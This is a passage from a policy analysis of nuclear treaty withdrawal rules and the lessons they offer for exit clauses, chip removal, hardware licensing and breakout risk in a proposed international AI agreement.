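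The point about planning was meant to cover a state that breaks no rule before it leaves. It would have been hard to apply, because a violation of a treaty's "objectives" is vaguer than a violation of one of its articles, and other governments would have had to prove what the leaver intended. In 2003, for example, North Korea said that its nuclear work was for electricity.

On 23 May 2005, a State Department adviser, Horn (2005), presented the US position to the conference in *NPT Article X*. She said that a state which leaves the treaty before remedying its violations remains accountable for them. She wanted the Security Council to meet promptly after any withdrawal notice and consider the state's reasons, the effect on international security, and ways to resolve the state's complaint without a withdrawal. The Council could ask the IAEA about the state's compliance record, its enrichment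 and reprocessing plants, and its stocks of uranium and plutonium. She also wanted the IAEA's Board to report any unresolved violation to the Council and consider suspending technical aid.

*No Easy Out* (Cirincione 2005), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, supported the American position and noted how close it was to the European one. The main difference is that Horn did not ask for a special inspection. Her proposals relied almost entirely on powers that the Council, the Board and the exporting states already had, so they needed no amendment to the treaty. But they would also have changed little in 2003, because the Council had those powers then and did not use them.

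### Making the Security Council respond

Bunn and Rhinelander wanted the Security Council to commit in advance to examining every withdrawal. Like Bunn and Timerbaev, they cite the treaty's requirement that a leaver send the Council a notice with its reasons, and the Soviet delegate's defence of that requirement in 1968. They conclude that states which joined the NPT accepted Council review of their withdrawals.

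On this view, the Council can also attach conditions to a withdrawal, and its authority continues after the notice period. They write that in 1993 the Council could have ordered North Korea to stop hiding its activities from inspectors and to remain a party until the dispute over compliance was settled. They also urged the 2005 conference to recommend Germany's bar on withdrawal to the Council. As precedents for general rules of this kind, they cite a 1992 statement in which the Council's leaders called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace, and Resolution 1540 of 2004, on keeping such weapons from terrorists.

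The Council has these powers under the UN Charter whatever Article X says. But by Bunn and Rhinelander's own account, China prevented the Council from restraining North Korea in both 1993 and 2003, and a clearer reading of Article X would not have removed China's veto.

#### Resolution 1887

The Council adopted part of the idea in Resolution 1887 on 24 September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and encouraged suppliers to seek the return of nuclear equipment from a state that leaves. Ford, a former American official, calls this non-binding resolution the only action anyone has taken along the lines governments had proposed.

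The Council promised to take up a case quickly, but not to reach a particular decision. It had met twice on North Korea between the January 2003 announcement and 10 April, and neither meeting produced a response. A prompt first meeting might have gained a few weeks, but it would not have brought China and the United States closer to agreement. No state has given notice since 2009, so the promise remains untested.

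#### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea left, wanted the Council to decide the consequences before the next case arose. He proposed a binding resolution that would apply to any state, in a January 2020 paper that Ford summarises. The resolution would give the IAEA wider inspection rights wherever the agency had found non-compliance with safeguards. It would also keep a leaver's sensitive plants under permanent safeguards and forbid the use of previously safeguarded material in weapons.

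The resolution would classify every notice of withdrawal as a threat to international peace, the legal finding that the Security Council needs before it can impose binding measures. An alternative version would do so only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation. That version would not have covered North Korea's first notice, which came before the IAEA Board's finding, but it would have covered its 2003 announcement.

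The main advantage of this design is that the Council votes before a state gives notice. At present, a permanent member can veto action against a friendly state after it gives notice. With a standing resolution in force, the same member would have to persuade the Council to repeal it, and any of the other four could veto the repeal. This protection would cover only the duties written into the resolution. Goldschmidt left specific penalties to later decisions, which a permanent member could still veto. The permanent members would also have to agree to the resolution first, and Ford sees little chance of that.

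### The conference papers from 2010 to 2022

The 2010 review conference agreed on a 64-point action plan but reached no conclusion about withdrawal. In 2015, 39 states, including all five nuclear-weapon states, took up the issue again in a joint paper, *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (United Nations, 2015). It built on a paper that Russia and Ukraine had submitted five years earlier.

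The 39 states cited Article 70 for the principle that a state remains responsible after withdrawal for violations it committed before, and said they did not want to amend the NPT. They adopted the European rule on counting the three-month notice period almost word for word. After a notice, the members and the Security Council would consult, and the IAEA's Board would meet as soon as possible to deal with a final inventory of everything under safeguards. The inventory would give other governments a reliable baseline just before inspectors lost access. In North Korea's case, it would have listed the 8,000 spent fuel rods, but not the plutonium that North Korea had never declared.

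Ford argues that Russia and China tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies, and so do not want withdrawal to become too difficult. Their support for the 2015 paper complicates that view, though they gave up little by signing. The paper did not mention special inspections or call withdrawal a possible threat to peace, as the European Union had done. It also lacked broad support, since its sponsors included no African, Latin American, Arab or Southeast Asian state.

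In June 2022 a more varied group, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, submitted *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022) for the tenth review conference, held that year. The Initiative's twelve members include Chile, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. They repeated the principle of continuing responsibility and left it to the Security Council to decide whether a withdrawal threatened peace. They also wanted the depositaries and other treaty members to try to persuade the leaver to stay, while addressing the "legitimate security needs" of everyone directly involved.

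Their most important addition was that a notice would be invalid unless it met all the requirements of Article X, including a concrete explanation of the extraordinary events. North Korea's one-day notice would then have had no legal effect. This goes further than the law professors Joyner and Kirgis, who treat a defective notice as a breach that does not prevent the exit. But the Initiative did not say who would declare a notice invalid, so each government would have judged for itself, as governments have done with North Korea since 2003.

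### Why none of the proposals became binding

Changing the NPT itself is almost impossible. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties (at least 96 of 191), including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party with a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The same states must then ratify it. Even then, it binds only those that have ratified it, so a government that wanted to keep an easy way out could decline to ratify.

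Review conferences offer an easier route, but they adopt their conclusions by consensus, so a single member can block a text. Although an agreed text would not amend the treaty, it could affect what the treaty means, because the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements among its parties. A state that might want to leave therefore has a reason to resist even mild wording.

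#### The objections

In 1968 Brazil complained that the duty to notify the Security Council would restrict withdrawal. This was an early form of the main objection, that the right to withdraw belongs to each state and others should not add conditions to it. The main resistance has since come from the Non-Aligned Movement, which includes most developing countries. According to Ford, the movement argues that the treaty already binds states without nuclear weapons while the five nuclear-weapon states keep theirs, so further limits on withdrawal would lock the lower tier into an unfair bargain. Some members also argue that they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995 in exchange for disarmament that has not happened.

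Ford criticizes this view, but the complaint about disarmament also appears in the movement's own statements. According to a United Nations record of a 2024 preparatory meeting, Indonesia, speaking for the non-aligned members, insisted that disarmament duties "could not be disregarded on the pretext of political and security factors". On this reasoning, the nuclear powers cannot ask for stricter terms for everyone else while they postpone their own disarmament.

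Some governments may also want to keep the option of leaving. Ford names Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Turkey's inclusion is odd, because it belongs to the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative and co-sponsored the 2022 paper.

Ford accepts part of the case against restricting withdrawal. He finds it unfair to change a treaty's terms after states have joined it relying on an express right to leave. He also would not tell an American ally, such as Estonia or South Korea, to give up its existence for the sake of the treaty if it had lost American protection and faced invasion. In support, he says the International Court of Justice accepted in 1996 that a state could use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, but the court said it could not decide that question definitively. The example of the threatened ally still counts against any rule that treats every withdrawal as an offence.

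#### The reply

Supporters answer that their proposals leave the right to withdraw unchanged. The Initiative's members wrote that they did not seek to "revise or alter" it, and Horn called it a sovereign right but noted that the treaty's other members have a sovereign right to respond. Several of the proposals apply only to states that have broken the treaty. Ford adds that non-nuclear states have the most to lose from a neighbour's withdrawal, because they have no nuclear weapons to deter a newly armed rival.

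The reply is convincing on responsibility for past violations, because that principle is already part of treaty law and restating it gives a junior member no new duty. It is less convincing on some of the other proposals. Permanent safeguards after withdrawal would be a new duty for most leavers, since their present safeguards agreements end when their membership does. Germany's proposed bar would have denied any state under suspicion the right to leave. These burdens would fall almost entirely on the lower tier, and the supporters offered no firmer disarmament commitment in return.

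### What the 2022 and 2026 conferences did

In August 2022 the conference president combined both sides' language in one paragraph of a draft final document, the United Nations' *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022). The paragraph said that the right to withdraw "should not be limited, restricted or undermined", but that a state that left would remain responsible for its earlier violations. It also said that nuclear material and equipment acquired before withdrawal should remain under safeguards. It did not mention Security Council review, special inspections or a bar on leaving during an investigation.

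The conference never adopted the draft. Russia was the only state to oppose adoption openly, according to the Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference*, although many others disliked parts of the text. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, gives the wording on Ukraine as Russia's main reason. The compromise on withdrawal therefore failed because Russia rejected the draft over other issues. Some members may not have accepted the compromise, but it is the closest the conferences have come to an agreed position.

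The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper from eleven states, still listed "discouraging withdrawal" among the subjects for members to consider. The next conference, in 2026, produced nothing on it. On 21 May, the day before the conference closed, its president, Do Hung Viet, cut the draft from 93 operative paragraphs to 45. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last version had sections on disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses and the review process, but none on withdrawal. The president had also removed all references to North Korea, the only state to have announced its withdrawal.

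The final dispute was over a sentence that said Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on naming Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the loss of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet saw no consensus and did not put the text to a decision. He told reporters that nobody had blocked it, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026), who blame the members collectively. The next review conference is due in 2031. Until then, the members' only collective answer to a withdrawal notice from Iran or anyone else is the Security Council's 2009 promise to discuss it without delay.

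### What to settle before an agreement enters into force

The NPT's members have spent more than twenty years trying to add rules on accountability to a treaty already in force. Negotiators of a new two-tier agreement have a better opportunity, because junior members have not yet given anything up and can ask for something in return, and no government knows which of them will later be accused of a violation.

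#### Keeping the evidence

A clause that only repeats Article 70 would leave the members where they were with North Korea, with a valid claim and no means of proving its extent. The right to investigate has to survive as well, for example:

A member that withdraws remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect. Inspectors keep their access to the sites, records and staff relevant to an open case until the panel closes it.

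Evidence would disappear faster under an AI agreement. Nuclear waste holds physical evidence of past reprocessing for decades, which is why the IAEA wanted to sample it. A developer that trained a model above the cap could erase the computer logs in minutes. Members should therefore deposit copies of the logs with the inspectors throughout their membership, so that a case can continue even if the leaver stops cooperating.

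The agreement should also make governments answerable for their developers. Under general international law, a state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does. The Outer Space Treaty makes each member responsible for its companies' space activities as well as its own, and an AI agreement could do the same for training runs.

#### Who finds a violation, and by what vote

The IAEA's Board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but Ford points out that the agency has no power to declare a violation of the NPT itself. That judgment falls to individual governments. Ford recommends that like-minded governments make their own findings and act on them when the Security Council is blocked. Such findings can support national sanctions, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a member may leave, because different governments would reach different answers.

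Under a new agreement, inspectors could establish the facts, and the same independent panel that rules on grounds for leaving could decide whether those facts amount to a violation. Junior members should choose half of the panel because they are the most likely to come before it. The agreement's members must then decide how far they can override the panel.

| Voting rule | Experience or precedent | Main weakness |
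|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all members | NPT review conferences have agreed on nothing binding about withdrawal | The accused state can block its own case |
| Council with vetoes | The Security Council called on North Korea to comply in 1993 and took no action in early 2003 | One powerful friend is enough to protect a violator |
| Majority of an elected board | The IAEA's Board referred North Korea to the Council by 31 votes to none in 2003 | A bloc can outvote an isolated member |
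| Finding stands unless members vote to reject it | The World Trade Organization's rules adopt panel reports unless all its members agree to reject them | A mistaken finding is hard to reverse |

The last rule suits a two-tier agreement best, though findings should be easier to reject than they are at the World Trade Organization. If two-thirds of the members could reject a finding within 30 days, neither the accused state nor a single ally could block a case, but the members would probably reject a plainly partisan finding. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does the opposite and requires consensus even for an inspection.

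#### Should an open case suspend the right to leave?

Germany's idea is attractive because a state that could not lawfully leave while inspectors were investigating it could not end the investigation by withdrawing. The state might stop cooperating anyway, as North Korea did, but it would still owe inspectors access to its sites, and other governments would be responding to a continuing violation.

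A suspension that waits for a formal finding can come too late, as it would have in 1993. Suspension should start when the inspectors open a case on stated evidence, or when a member refuses an inspection they have formally requested. An accusation from another government would not be enough. North Korea would have met the second condition by the time it gave notice on 12 March 1993, because it had refused the special inspection that the IAEA requested on 9 February.

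The suspension also needs a time limit, or it becomes a ban on leaving. The IAEA estimated in 2000 that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's original declaration. With no limit, even a state that cooperated fully could have been unable to leave for that long. An AI agreement could pause the notice period for up to six months while the panel considers a case, and for longer only if the member denies inspectors access. A member that cooperated could then leave even if the panel had found a violation, but the finding would stay on record and the member would still owe any remedy the panel had set.

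Iran's case calls for one exception. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board found it in non-compliance, and an unlimited suspension of the notice period would have kept Iran from leaving lawfully while other states bombed the sites under investigation. If an attack makes inspection impossible, the days when inspectors can't work should count towards the six months as though they had been admitted. Once the panel decides that inspectors can safely return, continuing to refuse them entry would stop the notice period again.

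## Removing the means of breakout before exit takes effect

A member can settle every claim against it and still leave with the equipment it needs for a breakout. An exit clause could require a departing member to return, dismantle or disable that equipment, or to accept inspections after it leaves. The NPT's exit clause requires none of this. Governments have proposed such requirements for years, and some suppliers of nuclear technology already include them in their own agreements.

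### What nuclear suppliers can demand back

Other members supply reactors and fuel partly because the recipient has joined the treaty. In *NPT Cluster 3*, a US statement at an NPT meeting, Fox (2014) said a state would abuse the right to withdraw if it left and then used those supplies to build weapons. Fox listed several remedies under discussion. Suppliers could require a departing state to return or dismantle what it had received from abroad, and anything it could not feasibly return would stay under safeguards permanently. Permanent safeguards would often apply, because a large reactor that has run for years is radioactive and very hard to move.

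The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative proposed more exact terms in 2022. Each export agreement would let the supplier demand its material and equipment back if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement, or if the IAEA's Board found the buyer in non-compliance. The supplier could also claim any plutonium or enriched uranium the buyer had made with those supplies. Otherwise, a buyer could return a reactor's unused fuel and keep the plutonium from the fuel it had already burned.

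Some measures of this kind are already in force. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires American nuclear cooperation agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states to give the United States the right to demand its supplies back if the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The buyer must also promise to keep safeguards on those supplies for as long as it has them, even if the cooperation agreement ends. Fox noted that conditions in bilateral agreements survive a withdrawal from the NPT.

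No binding rule makes all suppliers set the same conditions. According to Ford, the Security Council's Resolution 1887 only encouraged return clauses and urged suppliers to insist on lasting safeguards. Goldschmidt wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states coordinate their rules, to make lasting safeguards a condition of any sale. Until it does, a buyer that dislikes the condition can look for a less demanding seller. Ford would treat a buyer's refusal of a return clause as a sign that it may want weapons, but a government might also refuse because it does not want a foreign supplier to have leverage over its power stations.

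### Safeguards that outlast membership

Older IAEA safeguards agreements, such as North Korea's of 1977, do not depend on the NPT. Ford wants non-nuclear-weapon states to agree in advance that safeguards of this older type would apply if they left the treaty. Luxembourg proposed keeping all of a withdrawing state's existing nuclear material, equipment and facilities, including plants it had built itself, under safeguards and restricting them to peaceful use. Neither idea has become a general rule, for the same political reasons that have blocked other changes to the NPT's exit terms.

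### Testing the nuclear measures on North Korea

| Measure | Status | What it would have covered in North Korea in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of foreign supplies | In force in some supply agreements; proposed as a general rule | A research reactor from the Soviet Union |
| Safeguards on particular plants | In force where states have accepted them | The research reactor and a small experimental assembly |
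| Lasting safeguards on everything declared | Proposed | The 5-megawatt reactor, the reprocessing plant and 8,000 spent fuel rods |
| Dismantling of sensitive plants, whatever their origin | Promised in the 1994 Agreed Framework, never carried out | The same plants, though not the rods unless the rule also covered fuel |

A return rule would have recovered almost nothing that mattered, because North Korea had built the 5-megawatt reactor and the reprocessing plant itself and made its own fuel for the reactor. The rule could have covered the light-water reactors promised in 1994, but their key nuclear components never arrived.

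Safeguards that continued after withdrawal would have covered the right plants. But North Korea had expelled the inspectors while it still owed them access, so extending that duty past its exit would hardly have persuaded it to readmit them. The rule would have settled only a legal question, by making the reactor's restart a violation whether or not North Korea was still a party to the treaty.

If the stored fuel rods had been removed, North Korea would have had to wait for the fuel it unloaded in 2005, about two years after it restarted its reactor. Its breakout time would have been closer to two years than to a few months.

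### Article XV of the MIRI draft

The AI treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI requires removal regardless of who made the equipment. They write that these exit duties go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. Their draft is not a two-tier agreement, because it forbids all members to train models above the same threshold, but a two-tier agreement could adapt its exit clause. Article XV works as follows:

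1. A state decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement have jeopardized its supreme interests. This is the NPT's self-judging test, but the article does not require the state to give its reasons.
2. The state gives 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement's inspections.
3. During those 12 months it must cooperate with that body and with members of the Executive Council. Their task is to certify that after leaving it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems, or to train existing models further into such systems.
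4. Under their supervision, it moves all "covered chip clusters" and assets such as advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory and into the control of someone the Council approves. Alternatively, it makes them permanently inoperable.
5. Once out, it remains exposed to the draft's provisions on force against dangerous AI projects.

Under the fourth step, a leaver would lose the chips that serve its hospitals and banks along with those it might use for a forbidden training run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft on the website of MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It* book campaign, defines a covered cluster as a set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the definition includes every commercial data centre built for AI and many university machines.

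The companion draft also provides for the records that removal would need. Members register their clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors count a broken chip as working until they certify its destruction, so a member cannot write off chips on paper and keep them. When a member gives notice, its register serves as the checklist for removal.

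The same draft tries to keep chip-making equipment away from countries likely to withdraw. The agency that runs the agreement would approve a transfer only after assessing the risk that the recipient will divert the equipment or withdraw. Blocking a transfer is easier than recovering a factory later. But influential members could hold back a competing country's industry by calling that country unreliable, so the agency should publish its criteria and let the buyer appeal.

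#### Gaps in the clause

Article XV does not specify what happens if the twelve months end before the removal is complete. A withdrawing state must cooperate with certification, but its exit does not depend on receiving a certificate. As the article is worded, a state that had given up only half its chips by the last day would still leave with the other half, though it would be in breach of the agreement.

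The certificate also promises too much. Inspectors can confirm that every registered chip has gone, but they cannot establish that a country full of trained engineers is "unable" to build dangerous AI. If they took the word literally, they could never issue the certificate. A workable clause would tie the certificate to things inspectors can count:

> Withdrawal takes effect twelve months after notice, or when the inspectors certify that the member has removed or destroyed every item on its register, whichever is later. If the inspectors refuse the certificate without naming a missing item within 30 days, the panel shall issue it.

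The second sentence prevents the certificate from becoming a veto on leaving. The panel is the same independent one that would rule on the grounds for exit. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could use their seats on the Executive Council to approve each other as custodians of the chips. In a two-tier agreement, the same arrangement would give the joint lab more computing power each time a junior member left. The chips should go to a custodian with no AI programme of its own, which would sell them and pay the leaver. Article XV does not mention payment, but a government that expects to lose billions of dollars' worth of hardware has a strong reason to stop cooperating.

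A timetable would show early whether the leaver is cooperating. If it had to give up its largest clusters within three months and missed that deadline, the other members would still have nine months of the notice period to respond. It could keep the chips that run public services until last.

The duty should also vary with the reason for leaving. A member that leaves because the joint lab broke its promise of access has already lost the lab's models, and taking its chips as well would punish it for the lab's breach. If the panel has confirmed the breach, the member could keep enough chips to run its existing services, under monitoring that continues after exit.

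Removal still depends on the cooperation of a government that has decided to leave. North Korea stopped cooperating four days after its first notice, and a country leaving an AI agreement to race ahead would have the same reason to keep inspectors away from its chips. Scher and colleagues therefore mention three stronger measures, which they left out of their draft. Other members could use each one without the departing country's help at the moment of exit.

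### Shut-off switches

The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. Scher and colleagues present this as a way to make withdrawal harder. A country that left the agreement to race would lose its clusters as soon as the other side used the switch.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" command to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. A departing party could disconnect its chips on the day it gave notice, or remove the switches beforehand. Engineers could build switches that trigger when they lose contact, but a damaged cable might then set them off and destroy a data centre.

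Scher and colleagues think devices of this kind exist or would need only "a little technological investment". Political progress has been slower. The main American bill on chip security, the Chip Security Act, is aimed at smuggling. According to *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, its text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. The bill would still have officials study further mechanisms, which could include a kill switch, as critics note in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes such switches outright.

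A permanent switch is also dangerous, because hackers could trigger it, and in a crisis a government might use it first for fear that the other side was about to. Between two equal powers, the threat of retaliation offers some protection. In a two-tier agreement, a junior member might have to accept a switch in its own data centres without getting one in the joint lab's, and it could reasonably refuse. It could also reasonably refuse a fairer version that gave every junior member a switch over the lab, because any one of them could then shut the project down for everybody.

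### Chips that need continuing licences

A licensed chip stops working unless it keeps receiving permission, so a country that leaves the agreement gains nothing by disconnecting it. A reactor that needs imported fuel creates a similar dependence, but North Korea's reactor ran on fuel the country made itself.

#### How a licence works

Petrie's design places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout a chip. Each controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as routing data. Permission reaches a block in four steps:

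1. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
2. Whoever authorises use signs that number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature. If it is valid, the block adds a set amount to its stored allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip's results become useless.

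The random number stops an owner from using the same licence twice. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. To unlock a chip by force, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of a chip like the H100.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler variant in which a chip keeps running at reduced capacity after its licence expires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that licensing can also work at sites without an internet connection, because people can carry the requests and licences in and out.

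Several governments can share control by splitting the power to sign licences. Suppose, for example, that there are five keyholders and any three can issue a licence. One hostile government could not cut a member off, because the other four could still sign, and one friendly government could not keep a leaver's chips running on its own. If all five had to sign, any keyholder could block the licence for any member's data centres.

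#### What is ready in 2026

Petrie's design is for future chips, and existing ones do not contain these blocks. A version in firmware, the software built into a chip, could use security hardware that chips already have and would be available sooner. Petrie warns that the firmware version might not withstand a sophisticated physical attack, and a government that has the chips would be well placed to attempt one.

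Location tracking is much closer to use. In November 2026 Bill Foster, an American congressman, said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could build in the tracking required by the Chip Security Act (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's industry association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. In mid-November the bill was still under negotiation as part of the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version that gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement on exported chips. Tracking would help inspectors keep an accurate register of chips, but it would not stop a state that has left the agreement from using them.

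Licensed chips would enter service gradually as makers sold new generations. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), unauthorised use should become harder as the share of licensed chips grows. But for an exit clause, the number of unlicensed chips matters more than the share of licensed ones. If a member with 100,000 unlicensed chips bought 300,000 licensed ones, three quarters of its stock would stop working after exit, but the other 100,000 chips would run as before. An agreement that relied on licences would have to retire the unlicensed chips or make them the first to be removed.

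#### Failures and objections

Anyone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying the keys could disable the chips for good. Petrie's remedies include splitting the keys among several parties, keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences that last for days would give operators time to restore a broken connection.

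Petrie designed the system mainly against a well-funded private group working in secret. The paper's ambitious threat model covers a harder case, in which a state openly tries to unlock its own chips. A state leaving the agreement would be that kind of attacker, and it might also have helped make the chips. More simply, a member could leave its chips switched on but idle during its notice period and use the saved allowance after exit, because the allowance counts operations, not days. Limiting how much allowance a block can store would prevent this.

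Junior members would probably object that foreign governments could stop their data centres over a trade dispute that had nothing to do with AI. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia fears even location tracking would lose it the trust of overseas customers. A junior member would need a rule that the keyholders must keep issuing licences until the member's exit takes effect, unless the panel finds a violation. It could also ask for the joint lab's chips to need licences from the same keyholders.

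### Data centres in third countries

The members could put important data centres in countries that would confiscate or destroy them if their owner left the agreement. A junior member would use its chips over the internet. When its exit took effect, the host government would cut the connection and take control of the building.

Of the three devices, this one needs the least new technology. Chinese companies have used data centres in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia, to access powerful Nvidia chips that American rules keep them from buying (Wright, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, 2026). On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop this with a temporary rule (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026). It is too early to know how well the rule will work, but a government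 can order an end to remote access without collecting any chips from the user.

Siting data centres abroad would also lengthen a leaver's breakout time, because the leaver would have to build data centres at home and find chips to put in them. Construction alone would take at least about four months, on the figures Finke cites. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only members that inspectors had found compliant could buy advanced chips in large numbers, so a leaver could not openly replace the chips it had lost.

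The arrangement depends on the host. A government friendly to the leaver might delay cutting the connection, and a small country might give in to threats. A host could also seize the chips for its own breakout. Spreading a member's data centres over several countries would limit the damage in each case, though inspectors would have more sites to watch. The leaver could also copy its models home over the connection before the host cut it.

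A junior member might refuse to depend on foreigners for a service its economy needs every hour. The American rule gives it a concrete reason to worry, since the United States acted alone even though no country had left a treaty. The objection would be weaker if the agreement let each member keep a modest number of chips at home for essential services and placed only the largest clusters abroad.

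### What others can take back and what they cannot

| Item | Can the other members recover it or cut it off? |
|---|---|
| Registered chips | Yes, if the leaver cooperates or the chips need licences |
| Imported chip-making equipment | Yes, if the leaver cooperates |
| Remote access to chips abroad | Yes, if the host country agrees |
| Smuggled chips | Only if inspectors find them |
| Home-made chips | Existing ones, if registered; future ones only if the factories close |
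| Model weights | No |
| Algorithms and training methods | No |
| Trained people | No, although other members can offer them jobs |

Smuggled chips are the closest equivalent to North Korea's undeclared plutonium, because other parties cannot make a member return chips they don't know it has. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips had the combined computing power of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. A member with a hidden stock of that size could still train large models after inspectors had emptied every registered data centre.

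A country that designs and manufactures its own chips poses the same problem as one that builds its own reactor, because no supplier has a claim to the product. It can also leave out the licensing circuits. Article XV would take away its advanced chip-making equipment too, but few governments with a chip industry would sign that, given what the industry earns from customers outside AI. Most junior members import their chips, so the issue would not arise for them.

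Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a developer needs them to run it. They are stored in a file, which a party leaving the agreement can copy to ordinary disks and hide in an office. No inspection could prove that it had not done so. The same is true of the code and notes that describe how a developer trained the model.

The remaining means of breakout is what researchers know. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies had around 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and report a common view that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. The head of one Amazon laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would have inspectors interview such researchers and keep track of where they work, but a state that withdrew would no longer have to allow either. The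 remaining members could instead hire away some of its researchers. As a precedent, the draft mentions a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. An American law of 1992 also offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The withdrawing state could respond by refusing to let its experts travel.

A joint lab makes it harder to remove the means of breakout, because it would employ people from the junior members. When a government gave notice, the lab could end that country's nationals' access to restricted work the same day, but they would go home knowing how the lab trains models above the cap. Hiring nobody from the junior members would protect those methods, but it would deny them one of the main benefits of joining and make it harder for them to check what the lab was doing.

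### What a leaver could do with the remainder

Suppose a leaver gives up every covered cluster and keeps 16 H100s, the most that the companion draft leaves outside its definition. Each performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the time they would need for 10²⁴ operations, above which the draft bans training, is

10²⁴ / (16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or four years.

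The draft applies the limit to each cluster rather than to the whole country, so a leaver with 100 separate stocks of 15 chips would have no covered cluster and nothing to hand over. As a member, it could not link the stocks to get round the rule, but after exit it could bring all 1,500 chips together and reach 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days. An exit clause should therefore limit the total number of AI chips that a leaver keeps, wherever they are.

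A two-tier agreement would probably set its cap much higher than MIRI's threshold, which some models had already passed by 2025. If a model at the joint lab took 10²⁷ operations (an invented figure), the same 1,500 chips would need about 43 years to perform as many. But if better methods halved the computing power needed for the same result every year, then after five years the chips could match that model in about 16 months. A member that left with copied methods and good researchers would contribute to that progress, free of any limits on research.

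The leaver could use its copied models from the first day, including to help with its own AI research, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. It could also train them further. The companion draft bans further training above 10²³ operations, which 16 H100s could reach in about five months and 1,500 in under two days. The remaining members should assume that a leaver will keep the best model it had on the day it left and improve it. If they have removed its large clusters and can block new supplies, the leaver will have to find chips and build data centres before it can train a much larger model, which gives them time.

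## Penalties after exit and reasons to stay

Removing a leaver's chips gives the remaining members time to punish the leaver or persuade it to return. The Security Council was slow to punish North Korea, imposing its first binding sanctions only in October 2006, after a nuclear test.

### Sanctions on North Korea since 2006

The Council adopted Resolution 1718 unanimously on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea announced its first test. The resolution banned sales to North Korea of heavy arms, luxury goods, and technology for missiles and weapons of mass destruction. The Council also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the NPT, and ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons and observe the obligations of a non-nuclear member.

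Paulus and Müller (2006) explain in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test* that a state may leave a treaty but cannot lawfully escape a binding Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council could therefore reimpose the NPT's duties on North Korea without settling whether it was still a member. After the resolution, leaving the treaty no longer gave North Korea any legal freedom to build nuclear weapons.

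The Council added to the sanctions after further tests. These are the main steps, drawn largely from lists by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and from Uppsala University's *North Korea*:

| Resolution | Date | Prompted by | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | First nuclear test | Heavy arms, weapons technology, luxury goods |
| 1874 | June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
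| 2270 | March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Aviation fuel |
| 2321 | November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Mineral exports, helicopters |
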